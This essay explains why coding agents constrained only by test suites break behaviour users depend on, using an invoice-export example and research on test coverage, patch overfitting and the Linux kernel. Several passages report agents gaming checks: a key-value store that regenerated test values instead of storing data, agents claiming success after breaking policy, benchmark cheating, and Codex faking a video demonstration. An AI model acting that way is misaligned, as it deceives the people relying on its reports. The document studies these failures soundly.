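# Coding agents constrained only by test suites: why they break behaviour that users rely on

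## What a test suite checks and what users rely on

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Its main evidence that a change worked is usually the project's test suite, a set of automated checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Users depend on whatever the program does in practice, including behaviour that nobody thought to write a check for.

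Suppose a company sells billing software that exports the month's invoices as a spreadsheet. The columns are invoice number, date, customer, net amount, tax and total. Each month, one customer's bookkeeper pastes the export into a workbook, where a formula adds up the totals in column F. The company asks a coding agent to include each invoice's currency. The agent inserts a currency column after the customer's name, runs the tests, which all pass, and reports that the work is done. Column F now holds the tax, so the bookkeeper's formula gives a sum that is far too small, and the workbook shows no error.

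This is a regression, meaning that something worked before the change and does not work after it. The column order was customer-visible behaviour, which is anything a program does that its users can notice or build on, whether or not anyone promised or tested it. It was also untested behaviour, because it could change without making any test fail.

### What one test compares

A test supplies an input, performs an action and compares the outcome with an expected result. Bender, in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, gives a very small one: create a calculator, subtract 5 from 2, and check that the answer is −3. A test of the invoice export might look like this in the language Python:

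```python
def test_export_includes_total():
    invoice = Invoice(net=100, tax=20)    # input
    rows = read_csv(export([invoice]))    # action
    assert rows[0]["total"] == 120        # expected result
```

The last line is an assertion, so the test fails if its comparison is false. The test finds the total by column name, so it passes wherever the column is. This is reasonable, because tests that check every detail of the output tend to fail after harmless changes. Bender warns against such "brittle" tests because they make a program harder to change.

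Tests also differ in how much of the program they check. A unit test covers a small piece, such as the function that adds tax to the net amount. An integration test covers a few components working together, such as the export code and the database. An end-to-end test runs through the whole system as a user would, such as by logging in, pressing the export button and opening the file. As a very rough guideline, Bender suggests 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests, because unit tests run quickly, give stable results and make failures easy to trace.

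Unit tests are fast because they leave things out. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, another chapter of the same book, explains that they often replace a database or a remote service with a stand-in. The engineer who writes the stand-in may misunderstand the real service or never learn that it has changed, and the test will keep passing even though the stand-in doesn't behave like the real service. Unit tests also skip the configuration files that a live system starts with. According to Graves, configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages.

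Test suites are still worthwhile. Bender recounts that in 2005 the team behind Google's web server at one point had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team then required tests with every change, and within a year emergency releases fell by half. That drop is large enough to take seriously, although this is one team's history, told by its own company, and other things may have changed that year.

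### Running a line and checking its result

Teams often judge a suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check the results. Deleting the assertion from the export test above would leave coverage unchanged, but the test would then fail only if the code crashed.

Researchers measure this weakness by damaging code on purpose and rerunning the tests. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) emptied one method (a named block of code) at a time in 21 open-source Java projects. In every project, they found methods that the tests executed but that could be emptied without any test failing. In their example, a list raises a version counter whenever someone adds an item. The test adds an item and checks only that the list has length 1, so it still passes if the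 counter code is removed. The researchers then reviewed 101 such methods with the projects' developers, who considered only 30 of them worth more testing, though users might have chosen different ones.

In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) forced individual yes-or-no decisions in compiled Java code to go the other way. Across eleven projects, 18% of the decision outcomes that the tests had exercised could be flipped without making any test fail. That figure somewhat overstates how much the tests miss, because in a sample of 22 such outcomes, flipping about a third of them made no difference to the program's results.

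Their worked example shows how a sensible test can miss a real fault. A method reports whether two intervals touch without overlapping. The test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. Both checks still pass if a programmer mistakenly writes "the first ends at or before the start of the second" instead of "the first ends exactly at the start of the second". Adding a third pair, 0–10 with 15–20, does not increase coverage but exposes the fault, because the faulty method reports that these intervals touch when they are apart.

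Coverage gives some indication of how well a test suite finds faults, but less than its popularity suggests. *Silent Success* (2026) cites the best-known measurement, in which Inozemtseva and Holmes examined 31,000 suites for five Java systems. They found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for the number of tests in a suite.

### Where the expected result comes from

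Somebody has to supply the 120 in the export test. An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains the problem with a leap-year function. The function returns false for 1900, and to judge that answer, the tester must already know that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs no such rule exists in advance, and working out the right answer by hand takes a lot of work.

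Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what one would point to in defending a verdict. It may be a written specification, a separately built program that does the same job, an earlier version, or a person's stated criteria. It may be a language model's own knowledge, or merely the fact that the program did not crash. It may also be the present code, and then the test accepts whatever the code does today: it will catch a later change, but not a bug that is already there. (Developers do this deliberately in characterization tests, which record existing behaviour so that any later difference shows up.)

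*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) compares how many faults tests trigger with how many they detect. A language model wrote extra tests, guided by code coverage, for two collections of programming problems. The tests detected 18.2% of the faults in HumanEval and 23.5% in LiveCodeBench, but triggered roughly three times as many. The model had based its tests on what the code did, which is unreliable when the code is wrong.

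In the invoice case, no specification fixes the column order. The developer sees the order as an accident of how someone wrote the code, while the bookkeeper sees it as the file's format. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues more generally that the usual assumption of one true oracle for a system is unreasonable, because one engineer or user may disagree with another about the correct result.

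Even with a perfect oracle, a tester must decide how many inputs to try. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its owner needs every one to be right because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The remark is a little too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a function with few possible inputs can be tested completely, and a passing test does show that the code handles the inputs it tried correctly.

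But it settles them only for the property it compared. The agent's change put the columns in the wrong place for every invoice, so a single input could have revealed the error if an assertion had checked column order. Because none did, more inputs of the same kind would not have helped.

### Behaviour that users build on

Software engineers describe the bookkeeper's habit with Hyrum's Law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. The law concerns an API, the set of operations that one program offers to others. Winters writes in *What Is Software Engineering?* that with enough users, it does not matter what the maker promises, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

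Winters illustrates the law with an example similar to the invoice export. Many programming languages have hash tables, which are containers that don't guarantee the order in which they return their items. In practice the order often stays the same from run to run, so programmers write code that relies on it, sometimes without knowing. If a library sends the container's contents to another program, that program may rely on the order too. Some languages now shuffle the order to prevent this. Winters reports that some code then used the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so removing the shuffling would break that code.

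The law is a rule of thumb from long experience at Google, not a measurement. It depends on having many users, and an export with three customers may well have none who read it by position. The law also applies beyond APIs. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers extends it to systems of all kinds, including some that are not software.

The table lists kinds of behaviour that test suites often don't check, with invented changes to the same billing program as examples. A team could write a test for any of these behaviours.

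| Behaviour | Change that leaves every test passing | Effect on a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Order and format of output | Amounts appear as 1,200.00 instead of 1200.00 | The workbook treats them as text and leaves them out of the sum |
| Speed | The export looks up each customer separately | A year's export takes ten minutes and the nightly job gives up |
| Error messages | "Invoice not found" becomes "No such record" | A script that searches for the old words stops working |
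| Defaults | The export covers the last 30 days instead of the calendar month | Invoices from the 1st go missing in long months |
| Data already stored | The code expects a currency on every invoice | Invoices saved before the change no longer open |
| Steps across screens or services | Editing an invoice clears the date filter | A user who filters, edits and then exports gets every invoice |

Several of these omissions follow from how people write tests. Engineers mostly make up unit test data by hand, and Graves observes that such data covers a narrow range of cases and tends to reflect its author's biases. A test that uses three tidy, newly created invoices will not reveal a slow export or a problem with a record from 2019. Engineers also cannot write tests for uses they never thought of, and nobody anticipated most of the problems that users report.

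People disagree about whether the maker owes anything to users who rely on behaviour it never promised. Google's infrastructure teams have a rule for other teams at the company: a team that cares about a behaviour must write a test for it, and if a change passes all the team's tests but still breaks its product, the team must fix it. This works inside one company because every team can add tests to the shared codebase, but the bookkeeper cannot add a test to the billing company's suite. In a question-and-answer session published by ACM, the computing society, someone asked whether a user who relied on undocumented behaviour should bear the burden of adapting. The answer was "Yes and no". Proving misuse takes effort, and the damage usually spreads to that user's own users, who did nothing wrong.

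### How a coding agent decides that it has finished

Anthropic's manual *How Claude Code works* divides the coding agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the suite again.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's agent, Codex. A surrounding program sends the model a text containing the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the program executes the command, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead, so the model determines when to stop, based on the text accumulated by then.

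Test results are a convenient way to decide when a coding agent should stop. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that "Claude stops when the work looks done" and recommends giving the agent a check that returns pass or fail, so that it can keep working until the check passes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a stricter arrangement, in which another model sends the agent back to work until it meets a stated goal or runs out of turns. The goals it recommends include the number of tests passed.

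*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes an agent that ran the test suite four times while writing tests for a Python project. One run gave 16 failures and 77 passes, a later one gave 3 failures and 90 passes, and the agent continued until the suite passed. It never tried to measure coverage. An agent changing the program itself gets the same kind of feedback, and the counts don't reflect behaviour that no test checks.

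Most descriptions of coding agents also include a person. Willison (2025) described a skilled person who sets the task, reviews the result and "almost always" sends it back. "Almost always" is probably out of date, since agents have improved a good deal, but the reviewer still knows things that the tests don't cover. In its guide, Anthropic likewise expects the user to check the work by hand in the simplest kind of loop. In the most automated kind, an event or a schedule starts the agent and no person watches, though Anthropic recommends a second agent as reviewer.

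Tests are the only constraint when all such checks are absent and no user, reviewer or signal from production (the live system that customers use) can reject the change. The agent may still read the documentation or guess from the code that somebody cares about column order, but only a failing test can block its change. In the billing company, a colleague who had helped the bookkeeper set up the workbook would have objected to the new column on seeing it. Without that colleague, the bookkeeper objects after release, and the agent learns of the objection only if someone gives it a new task.

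## Why an agent working only against tests breaks untested behaviour

### Many different changes pass the same tests

The billing company's agent could have put the currency column in front of the invoice number, after the customer's name, or at the end of each row. The export test passes with any of these positions, but the bookkeeper's formula keeps working only if the new column goes at the end.

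Researchers who study automatic bug fixing call a patch (a proposed edit to the code) plausible if it passes every test supplied, and correct if it does what people intended, which somebody has to judge by hand. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that the two can differ because tests describe the intended behaviour incompletely, so a patch that passes a given suite can still fail a test outside it.

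An agent that edits the code and reruns the suite until everything passes will try again when a draft breaks tested behaviour, because a test fails. If the draft breaks only untested behaviour, the suite passes and the agent stops. Retrying therefore removes the faults that the suite can detect and leaves other faults as common as before.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose that users rely on 100 behaviours of a program and that the test suite checks 60 of them. Suppose also that each draft disturbs each behaviour with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest. About 63% of drafts then break something (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The agent rejects every draft that breaks one of the 60 tested behaviours and keeps going until it has a draft that breaks none of them. That draft still had a 1% chance of disturbing each of the other 40, so the probability that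 it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 33%.

The tests have nearly halved the risk, but more retries by the agent would not lower it further. If the probability of breaking each behaviour were 0.1% instead of 1%, the risk would be about 4%.

Several things could lower the 33% figure in practice. Testing 80 behaviours instead of 60 would bring it down to 18%. A smaller change usually disturbs less, and an agent is less likely to disturb any given behaviour if it looks for other programs that read the export or asks who uses it. Behaviours also share code, so a mistake that breaks an untested behaviour may also break a tested one, and the failing test then exposes the mistake. Other things could raise the figure. An agent that fixes one failing test after another may disturb something new with each edit, and sometimes the easiest way to pass the tests is to break something they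 don't cover.

### Repair programs that deleted the feature

Before coding agents, researchers built programs that repaired bugs by trial and error. One of them, GenProg, needed a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It deleted code or copied in code from elsewhere in the same program, ran the tests on each variant, and recombined the more successful variants until one passed every test or time ran out. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

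In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Part of the problem was careless testing. Of 414 reported patches, 304 gave wrong output for inputs in the test suite itself, and GenProg had accepted many of them because the test script checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. But of the 110 patches that gave the right output for those inputs, only 5 were correct, and 104 amounted to deleting functionality.

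Patches removed functionality mostly when a feature had only one test, and that test exposed the bug. Removing the feature, or a faulty check, made the test pass, and no other test covered what was lost. Some patched programs could no longer do ordinary work such as decompressing non-zero files. Another lost a safety check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3.

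The researchers also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its bad patches. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and when they added tests for those too, it produced none. The extra tests blocked the bad patches but didn't lead to any fixes, perhaps because GenProg couldn't make the edits that most of the correct patches required.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the same problem with tests that the repair tools never saw. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' course. For each program, the instructor had written a test suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated a second one, mostly by software, to reach every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs against the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated suite.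 The median patch passed 100% of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the generated ones. This is overfitting, a term from machine learning for a solution that fits the examples it was built on and does worse on new ones.

Patches overfitted less when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. Programs that already passed most of their tests before the repair were more likely to get worse than better, presumably because they had more working behaviour to lose. Mature products may face the same risk, although these programs were only about 20 lines long. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, only how many they had passed.

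Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in repair tools that derive a patch by logical analysis of the program instead of searching through random edits.

The percentages from these studies don't apply to coding agents. GenProg rearranged code without information about its purpose, while a language model can read names, comments and documentation, so there is no reason to expect nearly all of its passing patches to be deletions. But researchers still don't assume that a passing patch is correct. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which presents a new repair tool, includes a manual audit of every plausible patch, with a category for patches that pass the check but damage the program's intended behaviour.

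### Needs that nobody wrote down

Qi and colleagues suggest that human developers can work with weak test suites because they understand the application more broadly and want the patch to be right. A coding agent learns about the application mostly from the project's repository. Much of what users need is not there, such as the bookkeeper's workbook, which is on the bookkeeper's own computer.

The Qwen Team (2026), which trains Alibaba's language models, describes this difficulty in *The Verification Horizon*. The team turns real code changes from GitHub into training tasks. The original developers' intent may depend on offline discussions, the project's habits or the expectations of its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The task descriptions leave out much of this, and some refer to private chat messages that the agent cannot open.

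People also leave needs unstated because they seem obvious. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, asked an agent for a database with an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable version used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation starting. The researchers had assumed any reasonable design would leave some memory for handling requests. After they added a line about headroom to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free. They knew to add that line because the database had crashed, whereas the bookkeeper's need caused no crash.

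Nobody can write down every requirement in advance, though. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Berkeley, argues that people can judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind it. For example, a company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

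### A database that stopped storing data

Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that can make an accepted program fail in use. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have stated. The model gap is the difference between real conditions and the simplified model of them assumed in testing. Their main example comes from Liu and colleagues' work on key-value stores, which are simple databases that return the value saved under a given key.

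Liu and colleagues had agents write such stores from scratch. After each attempt, the surrounding system checked that the store was correct, measured its speed and passed the results back for the next attempt. After about 12 attempts without progress, the speed rose roughly sixfold. The gain surprised a reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests.

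The speed test generated each value with a formula from the key and a seed, a small number that starts the generator. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a request came in. The answers matched what the test had written, so the correctness checks passed. The store was fast because it kept so little data that everything fitted in memory. It would be useless to a real user, since no formula can recover a postal address from a customer number.

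Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The requirement gap was that the specification did not require the store to keep whatever values its clients supplied. The model gap was that the test values were predictable, while real ones are arbitrary. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other. The requirement gap is debatable, because a sample specification in Liu and colleagues' paper already requires a read to return the last value written. The store would violate that rule for any value the formula didn't produce, so one could attribute the whole failure to the test data.

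Another of their stores shows the model gap more clearly. It used each key as a position in a list, which worked because the test keys were closely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, such as names, it would have returned wrong results without reporting an error.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which the tests miss a breach of a requirement that somebody did state, under conditions that the team had already considered. The billing program could have all of these problems:

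- **Requirement gap:** nobody stated that the total must stay in column F.
- **Model gap:** the tests use new invoices, while the live database also holds old ones that have no currency.
- **Evaluation gap:** the specification says how to round tax, but no test checks the rounding.

More tests of the stated requirements, or a mathematical proof that the program meets them, could close the evaluation gap, but neither would stop the agent from changing the column order, because the requirements don't cover it.

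The key-value store is an extreme case because the agent was trying to raise a speed score, and dropping the data raised it. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking and note that it requires no intention to deceive. The billing agent, by contrast, was not rewarded for moving column F. Asking an agent to make a program faster or cheaper to run while keeping the tests passing is closer to the key-value store case, and a team that does so should expect more than accidental damage.

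### Broken business rules raise no error

If code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error message that the agent can read and act on, but a wrong price usually produces no message. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) studied this difference by giving coding agents office work in Odoo, which companies use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote and ran scripts to complete 20 tasks for an invented company, following its written policies. The researchers then compared the company's database with the correct result.

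In a first trial of ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent using Claude reliably scored above 80%. As the researchers added constraints, the agents began to lose track of the rules. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's script checked whether the vendor's name contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". In a staffing task, an agent ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive. Odoo rejects badly formed data but did not flag breaches of company policy. The agents almost always reported success.

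The study involved no test suite, and its agents used software rather than changing it. The models date from 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the missing error message is a property of the software. Breaking a company's policy produces an error only if somebody has written a check for it, so a stronger model gets no more feedback from Odoo than a weaker one did.

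Researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, described in 2026 what users see when such faults occur. They built more than 15 applications by telling five coding tools what they wanted, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The table gives examples from four of these patterns.

| What the user sees | What happens in the code |
|---|---|
| A shopping total without the promised discount | The rule is 10% off orders over $40, but the code takes 10% off individual items over $40 |
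| A "Generating…" message that never goes away | The request for a summary fails, and the code reports the error only in a console meant for developers |
| The summary "Today was a good day…" regardless of the journal entry | The agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request fails and the code shows a fixed sentence |
| Tasks in the wrong order after the user drags one down the list | The code updates only part of the stored order |

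For a single $50 item, the right discount rule and the wrong one both give $45. For three $20 items, the customer should pay $54, but the agent's code charges $60. If the team's only test uses the single item, the suite passes. If the agent writes another test, it may repeat its misreading of the rule there.

DAPLab tested the tools in November 2025 and did not report how often each pattern occurred. Many of its examples are new features that never worked, so they are not regressions, but they show why users may take a long time to report such a fault. The application keeps running and displays something believable, and the customer has to know what the total should be to notice the error.

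### Outdated tests that still pass

A test can still pass after a code change but no longer protect a behaviour. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a software library for reading web pages. A developer changed how jsoup indents the pages it writes out. Several tests failed because the output no longer matched the expected text. Another test, `unwrap`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the text, so it could not detect a change in layout. The developer rewrote `unwrap` to compare the layout as well, and added a test for the new indentation.

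Shang and colleagues collected 314 changes of this kind from ten Java projects to make a benchmark called TEBench. They gave agents the changed program with its old tests and asked them to update the tests and add any that were missing. They then compared the tests each agent changed with those the developers changed, using an F1 score that is high only if the agent changed most of the same tests and few others. A perfect match scores 100%.

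Seven combinations of agent software and language model scored an average of 60% for tests that failed, 53% for missing tests and 36% for outdated tests that still passed. The agents mainly had trouble finding the outdated tests. In tasks that involved only outdated tests, their updates scored 78% for quality, not far below the 84% in tasks that involved only failing tests.

The record of OpenAI's Codex working on jsoup shows how it missed `unwrap`. Codex ran one test file, fixed the failure it found and added a test of its own. It then ran the whole suite and fixed two more failures in another part of the project. It stopped there because every test passed and coverage was adequate. Codex had been told that passing tests were not enough, but the additional check suggested in its instructions was coverage, which could not expose the problem with `unwrap` either.

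These scores measure agreement with the original developers, whose choices may not have been the only sensible ones. The agents were updating tests and weren't allowed to change the program, so the study doesn't show how often agents break behaviour that users rely on. It does show that these models, from early 2026, handled failing tests much better than outdated tests. A newer model may narrow the difference by reasoning more about what each test is for. Until somebody corrects a test like `unwrap`, a later change can damage the layout without making the test fail.

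### What training rewards

Tests also influence agents during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high reward more likely. To build such tasks, the Qwen Team takes a finished change from GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the program to its earlier, faulty state. The model then tries to write a fix, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. The team says that developers widely regard this as the most reliable reward for such tasks, but that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". *CodeMidas* (2026) likewise describes training with rewards from automatically written tests, without a second model to judge the work.

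Agents can also be trained on rewards other than test results. According to *CodeMidas*, SWE-RL rewards a patch for resembling the developers' own. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists security, readability and human preference among the goals that rewards can reflect. The Qwen Team also uses feedback from users and has agents try out finished web pages in a browser. To improve its test-based training, it removes tasks whose tests don't match the description and monitors the model for cheating, such as looking up the original fix. With both measures, the share of benchmark tasks that the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

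These papers document the rewards, but it is an inference that such training makes agents careless about untested behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that it does, because a model rewarded when code runs and tests pass may learn to treat this as success in general. They did not compare models with different training, so the missing error messages could explain their results just as well.

An automatic review found that one of the Qwen Team's models overfitted to the visible tests in 30% of its attempts at training tasks. Those attempts succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all the model's attempts, so it isn't clear that the reward favoured overfitting.

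If two patches differ only in where they put the currency column, and no test checks the column order, both receive the same reward. Training on that task therefore does not favour the patch that leaves the total in column F.

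## What human developers rely on when they have few tests

Developers often argue in forums that coding agents need tests to stay on course once a job grows past a few thousand lines, but that tests describe only a small part of what a program does. They add that people have written very large programs with few tests and kept them working. They conclude that people must rely on constraints that tests do not express, which an agent with only the tests lacks.

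The usual reply is that people cause regressions too. Nobody expects a human team to ship without mistakes, so the tests don't have to catch everything and the agent doesn't have to be perfect. A team can keep changes small, use tools that trace which screens a change affects, and have a person try the program before and after each change.

The commenter pron doubts that this is enough, citing an attempt in which agents failed on a program that was smaller, better tested and better specified than almost any real one. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a public debate between the programmers Andrew Kelley and Jarred Sumner about whether tests can catch the bugs in "1 million lines of unreviewed slop". Bau argues that a codebase of that size is harder to test than it seems, and that most programmers oversimplify when they think good testing can make it work.

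### How much programmers test

Much software has few tests or none, though this is less common among large programs. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17% of about 82,000 open-source projects. The share was 8.4% for very small projects, 16.5% for small ones, 31% for medium ones and 67.2% for large ones. A project with a single test file counts as having tests, so the share with thorough tests must be lower.

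Other counts differ widely, depending on which projects the researchers included. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites one study that found test cases in 61.65% of more than 20,000 non-trivial GitHub projects, and another that found automated tests in only 8% of non-trivial open-source Android apps. The GitHub study, by Kochhar, Bissyande and colleagues (2013), also found only a weak correlation between the number of test cases in a project and the number of bugs. A large project with many users is likely to have both more tests and more reported bugs, so this result doesn't show that the tests were useless.

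*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) reports what 2,443 programmers did in their code editors over two and a half years. They read, changed or ran tests in only 43% of the 3,508 projects. When a project had tests they could run from the editor, they ran one in only 8% of sessions. They spent a quarter of their time on tests, though they thought they spent half. The recordings left out manual testing, dedicated testers, and tests run from the command line or on a shared server, so these projects got more testing than these figures show. Still, a coding agent that reruns the suite after every few edits runs tests far more often than most of these programmers did while writing code.

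### Linux, SQLite and Centaur

Corbet (2025), in *Toward the unification of kselftests and KUnit*, recalls that the Linux kernel, the very large program at the core of the operating system, had no formal testing setup for many years, and that people joked that testing was the main reason to keep users around. The kernel gained one set of tests in 2012, about two decades after its first release, and another in 2019. Both have grown a good deal, but many kinds of kernel testing require particular hardware.

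The kernel did have a strict rule about users. *Handling regressions*, a page of the kernel's documentation, gives "We don't cause regressions" as the first rule of kernel development. In statements that Leemhuis (2026) collected for a proposed update to that page, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, says that the rule is always about "breaks user workflow" and has never been about documented behaviour. A failing test is a warning sign, but a change is a regression only if it breaks a real user's workflow, so developers can change anything as long as nobody notices.

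One of Torvalds's examples resembles the invoice export. The kernel publishes a list of numbers about each running program, and other software reads them. The kernel prints zeros in place of numbers that no longer exist or that its developers decided were a mistake to show, so software that reads the list still works. In 2019, Torvalds even withdrew a change that had no fault of its own. It improved how the kernel read and wrote data but exposed an old bug elsewhere, and a user's upgrade failed.

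Torvalds introduced the rule because developers kept fixing two bugs and adding a new one. A fix that let one computer wake properly from sleep would break another, so the kernel never became reliable. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied sequences in which the fix for one regression causes the next in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. The rule has a few exceptions, mainly for serious security holes and for breakage discovered only after most people have come to rely on the new behaviour.

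SQLite, a small database built into other programs, took nearly the opposite approach. By its developers' count, version 3.42.0 (2023) had about 156,000 lines of program code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 times as much. The tests exercise every branch in the core code in both directions. The developers don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it. Even so, an outside researcher, Manuel Rigger, found that SQLite gave wrong answers in many cases, most of them obscure.

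The processor company Centaur had almost no hand-written tests, but it tested constantly. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by Luu, describes how it worked in 2013. Centaur had about 1,000 machines for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new randomized tests, while the rest repeated old tests that had once found a bug. Running all the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. One or two engineers sorted through the failures and rejected false alarms. Centaur had no unit tests, and nobody reviewed code unless its author asked. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

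By Luu's estimate, testing took 55% of Centaur's effort, so Centaur doesn't support the idea that people can manage without tests. The bug count is also one former employee's recollection, and a processor that has to run existing software has an unusually clear standard for correct results. Luu has heard many reasons why the method can't work for ordinary software, but reports having since made it work in every case someone named. For the invoice export, testing with random invoices could expose a crash or a wrong sum, but it could expose the moved column only if the test also compared the new version's file with the old version's.

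### Knowing why the code is there

Someone who has worked on a program for years can often explain a line that looks pointless. The computer scientist Peter Naur called this kind of understanding a theory of the program, which its programmers carry in their heads. Goedecke, a software engineer, uses this idea to describe working with agents. Only about 10% of what the agents produce ends up in Goedecke's work, and judging whether each piece fits the theory takes nearly all of Goedecke's time. Goedecke is unsure whether agents can build such a theory themselves. They do make working changes, but this would show that they have a theory only if making a working change required one.

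Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, is more pessimistic, arguing that an agent decides everything from a local view because it doesn't see other agents' runs or the decisions behind earlier changes. So it duplicates existing code or handles the same thing in two different ways.

A team can give an agent a good part of this memory, but only what somebody has written down. Torvalds complains when a fix has no link to the bug report behind it, because later developers need to know why something failed the first time. An agent can follow such a link too. Teams can also keep a file of instructions that the agent reads before each task, although Zechner points out that somebody has to see an agent make a mistake before they can add a warning about it.

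### Hearing from users and being one

Linux could manage with few tests partly because its users complained and its developers had to respond. Torvalds's rule of thumb is that developers should fix a regression within about a week of learning which change caused it. If there is no obvious fix, they should take the change out and think again. This also spares maintainers from being pestered about an unsolved problem.

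Agents can receive complaints as well. Luu built a system that turns support tickets into pull requests (proposed code changes) and tries to add tests that would have caught the bug. People at Luu's company review every fix, and so far they know of no false positives. The agent gets some feedback from users this way, but only after something has broken and only from users who notice.

Developers who use their own product can notice a problem before any customer reports it. In July 2025, Torvalds lost sound on a computer running a new kernel and suspected that somebody had renamed a configuration option, so that the old setting no longer applied. In *A Few Words on Testing*, Ball describes two programs made for programmers, the terminal Ghostty and the code editor Zed. Ball considers both among the best software Ball has ever used, and has merged changes to both without tests. Both have extensive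 tests for their core parts, but fewer overall than Ball expected, and Ball now wonders whether tests are only a symptom of whatever produces quality. The developers' own use of these programs likely contributes to their quality, since people who build a code editor can spend all day in it, while those who build a billing program probably use theirs much less.

An agent can try the product too, as Willison recommends in *Agentic manual testing*, but somebody may have to check what the agent tried. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had caused a user interface bug and to prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu got a different result when trying both versions by hand. Codex had faked the demonstration in an artificial browser environment it had built.

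Even if the agent properly tried out the invoice export, it would see only a readable spreadsheet with a sensible currency column, unless it also had the bookkeeper's workbook.

### Review and care in unfamiliar code

Kernel developers also put a lot of work into reviewing one another's changes. *Learning From Developers* (2026) counted 386,535 messages over ten years on the mailing list for just one part of the kernel, memory management. That is about a hundred a day, including both proposed changes and discussion of them. A reviewer can object to a change that passes every test, for instance because a similar one caused trouble years ago.

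This depends on what the reviewer knows. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) studied faulty bug fixes in Linux and three other operating systems and found that the developers and reviewers of those fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. Agents can review code too, and Luu has had good results from giving several agents different roles, including contrarian. A reviewing agent may catch errors that the first agent missed, but not those that depend on facts outside the repository.

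Developers who know that they are in unfamiliar code can make a smaller change or ask someone who has worked there before. They don't always do so. In the study by Yin and colleagues, 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files in question. (This doesn't show how much riskier newcomers are, because the figure leaves out how many of the correct fixes were also theirs.)

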